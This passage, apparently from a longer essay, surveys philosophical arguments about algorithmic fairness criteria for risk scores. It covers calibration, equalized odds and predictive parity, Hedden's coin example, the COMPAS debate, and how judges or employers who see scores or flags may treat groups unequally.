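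For decisions, Hellman compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, rather than defending equalized odds. This ratio seems to show how a system weighs the two mistakes. In ProPublica's counts, it is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Equal ratios are a weaker requirement than equalized odds, since the ratios would match even if both error rates were 10% in one group and 40% in the other.

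Hellman also treats unequal ratios only as evidence of unfairness, because a single standard of proof can produce different ratios in different populations. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court applying the same standard would free far more of them than of 100 people arrested for good reasons. Hellman takes unequal ratios as a reason to check whether the data are biased, for instance because arrests partly reflect policing. They are also a reason to ask whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, as a parole board would if it held a prisoner's childhood abuse against him.

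Both of Hellman's measures apply to the same label, "high risk" or "low risk", so the theorems prevent a system from satisfying both predictive parity and equal error rates. Applying the belief-related measure to the score instead would remove that conflict.

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides an algorithmic system into a model that estimates a probability and a rule that turns the estimate into an action. Either can be unfair on its own. An employer who thinks women can't work hard has a biased belief, even if a woman gets the job anyway. Another employer might prefer the children of long-serving staff because of a correct belief that they are more productive. That belief isn't biased, but the policy may deny a fair opportunity to equally talented children of recent immigrants. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*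 (Hinsch, 2026) similarly separates procedural fairness from distributive justice.

Beigang leaves open which criterion should detect biased predictions, but his worked example uses balance, which he calls "equalized odds". This reverses the natural proposal by applying a condition on errors to the score. He evaluates the decision rule as if predictions were perfect, so error rates don't affect that evaluation.

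The example violates both balance and calibration by group, so it doesn't show that balance is the better test. Eight people receive a predicted risk of crime of 0.2 or 0.8, depending on their neighborhood. Half of the white people and half of the nonwhite people commit a crime. Among those who don't, the average score is 0.2 for white people and 0.5 for nonwhite people, which violates balance. Calibration fails because the one white person with a score of 0.8 commits a crime, while only two of the three nonwhite people with that score do.

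Beigang's second example makes a better case for separating the two stages. A model predicts university success equally well for applicants with and without dyslexia, but a smaller share of those with dyslexia are admitted. If the university thinks dyslexia shouldn't affect admission, improving the model won't help, but using a different cutoff for applicants with dyslexia could.

Petersen and colleagues focus on the score, which they consider fair if it is similarly informative about every group. This requires similar calibration and similar "discriminative ability", meaning how well the score separates positives from negatives. One measure of discriminative ability is the area under the ROC curve. Neither condition implies the other. For instance, a score slightly below 0.5 for every negative and slightly above 0.5 for every positive separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

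They reject separation of the score because even people's true risks can violate it, so a developer who enforced it would have to give up estimating those risks. They also warn that a score can meet both of their conditions and still lead to unfair allocation. If a hospital reserves a scarce treatment for the patients with the highest scores, one group's share of the treatment may be much smaller than its share of the people who need it.

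### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) looked for a perfectly fair algorithm and then asked which criteria it could violate. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he imagines that each person receives a random biased coin, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. The algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

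Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, half of the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet most of the usual measures differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
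| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden therefore considers it perfectly fair and concludes that none of the criteria it violates is necessary for fairness. These include both equal error rates, which was ProPublica's criterion, and predictive parity, which was Northpointe's. The example does not rule out calibration by group, which the algorithm satisfies because a score equals the coin's true chance in both rooms.

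The measures differ because outcomes are easier to predict in room A, where the coins are strongly biased, than in room B, where every coin is fairly close to 0.5. For the same reason, the area under the ROC curve is 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B, so the example also counts against the view that fairness requires similar discriminative ability. Petersen and colleagues could answer that the score is less informative about the people in room B, even if nobody is to blame.

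The example doesn't count against calibration, but calibration still needs an argument in its favor. Hedden gives the usual one, that a score should be the same evidence about members of every group. He adds that this argument may support only sufficiency, and that the further requirement that scores match actual frequencies is about accuracy rather than fairness. Nielsen and Stewart describe another view, on which overestimating people's risk is unfair even if the error is the same in every group.

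One might object that a prediction can't be unfair unless someone acts on it. Hedden replies that this would concede that his algorithm is fair. He also mentions philosophers who think that beliefs can wrong people. In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most Black men at the club worked there, her belief still seems objectionable. If so, a belief or a score may fit the evidence and still be morally objectionable.

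Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, so it allows further requirements on decisions. He compares a fair algorithm that has harmful effects to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. A city can keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes. Similarly, a court could keep a fair score and change how it uses the score, perhaps by setting different cutoffs for different groups.

### Are people like coins?

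In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of the coin example accept that most statistical criteria aren't necessary for the fairness of every automated system. But they argue that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of the most common ones.

A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a defendant's score usually reflects how often other people with similar records were arrested again. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, can influence how people behave and what the data contain about them. He answers that a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. He also replaces the coins with real predictions, such as of recidivism, and again assigns people to rooms at random.

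This answer works against the view that equal error rates are always necessary, but it is less convincing against the view that they are necessary when group membership affects the evidence. Random assignment ensures that a person's room does not affect the evidence, so the version with real predictions leaves out the feature that makes race a concern.

If calibration is meant to make a score mean the same thing for everyone, calibration by race isn't enough, because people belong to many groups. The same COMPAS score, for example, corresponds to different reoffense rates for women and men. Nielsen and Stewart prove that a score is calibrated for every possible group only if it predicts perfectly, which makes sense because a group can consist of one person. Defenders of calibration therefore have to decide which groups matter, and the idea that scores should fit the evidence doesn't settle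 that.

### The case against equal false positive rates

Hedden uses his example against many criteria at once. Another philosopher, Robert Long, focuses on one of them, equal false positive rates, in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. He argues that this criterion doesn't measure fairness and that calibration is the one to keep.

One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the four-score population, a cutoff of 0.4 wrongly flags 1,000 of the 5,000 negatives in H. Suppose the police now arrest another 5,000 members of H, all with a score of 0.05. That adds 4,750 negatives, none of whom are flagged, so the false positive rate falls from 20% to about 10%. The same 1,000 people are still wrongly flagged, and another 5,000 have been arrested for little reason.

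The 20% rate is the share of the group's negatives who are flagged, not any particular person's chance of being flagged. At this cutoff, every negative with a score of 0.4 is flagged and none with a score of 0.3 is.

A defender of equal error rates could answer that changing the population only manipulates the measure. Among the people who come before a court, innocent members of one group may still be flagged more often than innocent members of another, and the court should be able to explain why. Higher scores are a good explanation only if the evidence behind them is sound.

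Sharad Goel argues for a third approach in a talk announced in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*: it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly. This gives decisions their own criterion, which differs from equalized odds. It usually means applying one cutoff to the best available estimate of risk and accepting whatever error rates result.

### The case for equalized odds

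The intuition behind equalized odds is that innocent people have an equal claim to protection from mistakes. Hellman describes a similar principle, defended by Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, that equal protection requires everyone to face the same risk of mistaken conviction. But a conviction concerns a past act, so the defendant is already guilty or innocent at trial, whereas a court deciding on pretrial detention is predicting something that hasn't happened yet.

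Some philosophers adapt equalized odds to predictions by changing what counts as a mistake. They classify a defendant by whether his actual chance of reoffending is above the cutoff at the time of the decision, and treat what he later does only as evidence of that chance. The revised criterion requires that people whose actual chance is below the cutoff be equally likely to be flagged in every group, and likewise for people whose actual chance is above it.

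The algorithm in the coin example satisfies this version of the criterion. It predicts heads for everyone whose coin favors heads and for nobody whose coin favors tails, so the revised true and false positive rates are 100% and 0% in both rooms. More generally, if scores equal people's true chances, a common cutoff always satisfies the revised criterion.

The criterion adds a requirement when the evidence about people is imperfect. Suppose a court flags defendants without steady work. Because H has had fewer opportunities, 40% of its members whose true risk is low might lack steady work, compared with 10% in L. Low-risk members of H are then four times as likely to be flagged as low-risk members of L. Defenders of the criterion see this as a common effect of social marginalization, which produces evidence against people even when they pose little risk.

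The revised criterion is hard to check because nobody can observe a defendant's true chance of reoffending. ProPublica could count how many people were arrested again, but not how many were low-risk when the court assessed them. Unequal error rates in such data may be a sign that the revised criterion fails, but the coin example shows they can also occur when it holds. The revised criterion can also still conflict with calibration. If race carries information about risk that the other data miss, a score must use race to be calibrated by group, and this can push low-risk members of one race above the cutoff.

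### Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) answer that it depends on the context. They use "calibration" to mean sufficiency. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which roughly means treating people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, in a way that leaves members of that group worse off.

Loi and Heitz compare two cases in which scores violate sufficiency. In the first, a recommendation system provides the scores, and members of one group can expect to be worse off as a result, which is discrimination. In the second, a decision-maker uses the scores, but the false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups, and in this particular case neither group is worse off. Loi and Heitz conclude that the second system doesn't discriminate.

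The first case challenges Hellman's view that predictive accuracy is mainly about belief, because misleading scores can harm the people who rely on them. The second case challenges Hedden's suggestion that calibration is always required. Hedden could reply that a score can be unfair to people without leaving them worse off, so the disagreement is partly about what "unfair" means.

The poster *Fair equality of chances* proposes how context could determine the criterion. Under its theory, people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same expected benefit, regardless of group. If the benefit is release from jail and not reoffending is what justifies it, the theory gives equalized odds. If the benefit is the outcome and the decision justifies differences in it, the theory gives sufficiency. For example, patients selected for the same operation should have the same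 chance of recovery whichever group they belong to.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, describe calibration as a measure of how well predicted probabilities perform, not a fairness concept in itself, and consider equalized odds misleading. They prefer criteria that are specific to the case and sensitive to the information an algorithm uses. Fair and unfair procedures can produce identical scores and outcomes, so no criterion based only on scores and outcomes can always tell them apart.

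The case for calibrating the score seems stronger than the case for equalized odds. Anyone who relies on a probability has a reason, even apart from fairness, to want it to be correct for each group they might consider. The case for equalized odds also requires an argument that unequal error rates reflect something unfair, and that argument is stronger in some settings than in others.

### Where to make the adjustment

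Someone who accepts both criteria still has to choose how to meet them, because an accurate score with a common cutoff rarely meets both. Reich and Vijaykumar's method fits poorly with the idea that scores are like beliefs, because it discards evidence to produce better-distributed decisions.

Using the best score with a separate cutoff for each group respects that idea, but it can look like discrimination. Hellman imagines a jury that may convict white defendants only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but may convict Black defendants if their guilt is more likely than not. She thinks this is plainly unequal treatment by race. A court with separate cutoffs would also require different amounts of evidence for different groups. Its purpose might be better than the jury's, but someone flagged at a risk of 30% could still object that people in the other group are flagged only at 50%.

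### When a judge sees the score

*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that as scores rise, courts are generally less willing to grant bail or parole and more inclined to impose long sentences. If every increase in the score can lead to harsher treatment, the score works like a decision with many levels. The natural proposal is based on the opposite assumption, that a score does nothing to people until someone makes a yes-or-no decision.

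Suppose a judge in the four-score population detains each person for 100 days multiplied by their score. Among people who would not reoffend, those in L then spend an average of 13 days in detention and those in H spend 27. The same gap appears if many judges instead flag people using their own cutoffs, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person's score is then the share of judges who flag them, so the judges flag, on average, 13% of the people in L who would not reoffend and 27% of those in H.

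Other detention schedules have a similar problem. Compared with H, L has an extra 40% of its negatives at 0.05 instead of 0.3, and an extra 7% at 0.4 instead of 0.9. If detention never gets shorter as the score rises, each difference lowers the average detention of L's negatives relative to H's, unless the judge treats the two scores involved the same. So the only such schedules that give innocent people in both groups the same average detention are those that ignore the score or use it only to flag people who score 0.4 or higher.

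Such a gap isn't automatically unfair. Hedden notes that one could attach payoffs to the scores in the coin example without treating anyone differently because of their room. But anyone who objects to unequal false positive rates has the same reason to object here, since innocent people in one group bear a heavier burden. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives. By that standard, the judge's response to the score must be fair even if the score is only a prediction. If the judge responds in proportion to a calibrated score, equal average treatment across groups, for the innocent and for the guilty, is the same as balance, which the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues rules out in this population.

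### When others see only the flag

A court could avoid this by hiding the score and showing only the flag. In the four-score population, a cutoff of 0.4 gives equal error rates, but a flag means a 50% risk in L and an 80% risk in H.

An employer may later learn that someone was flagged but not know the person's group. If the groups are the same size, 68% of all flagged people are positives, so the employer will overestimate the risk of a flagged member of L and underestimate that of a flagged member of H. An employer who knows the group can correct for this, but only by treating people with the same flag differently, which calibration was supposed to prevent.

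Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, if the women an employer rates as "qualified" do better than the men with that rating, the rating isn't necessarily unfair to anyone.

Hellman's exam suggests that we can distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones by asking who gains and who loses from the inaccuracy. If employers don't know which group flagged people belong to, flagged members of L lose because they appear riskier than they are, while flagged members of H gain because they appear less risky than they are. The complaint is therefore more serious for a flag that follows people for years than for one that a court uses once and then deletes.

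Giving later readers the score as well as the flag would correct the mistake, but they could then treat people with higher scores more harshly, just as the judge might. A court can commit to deciding by a cutoff, but it usually can't make an employer or a landlord do the same.
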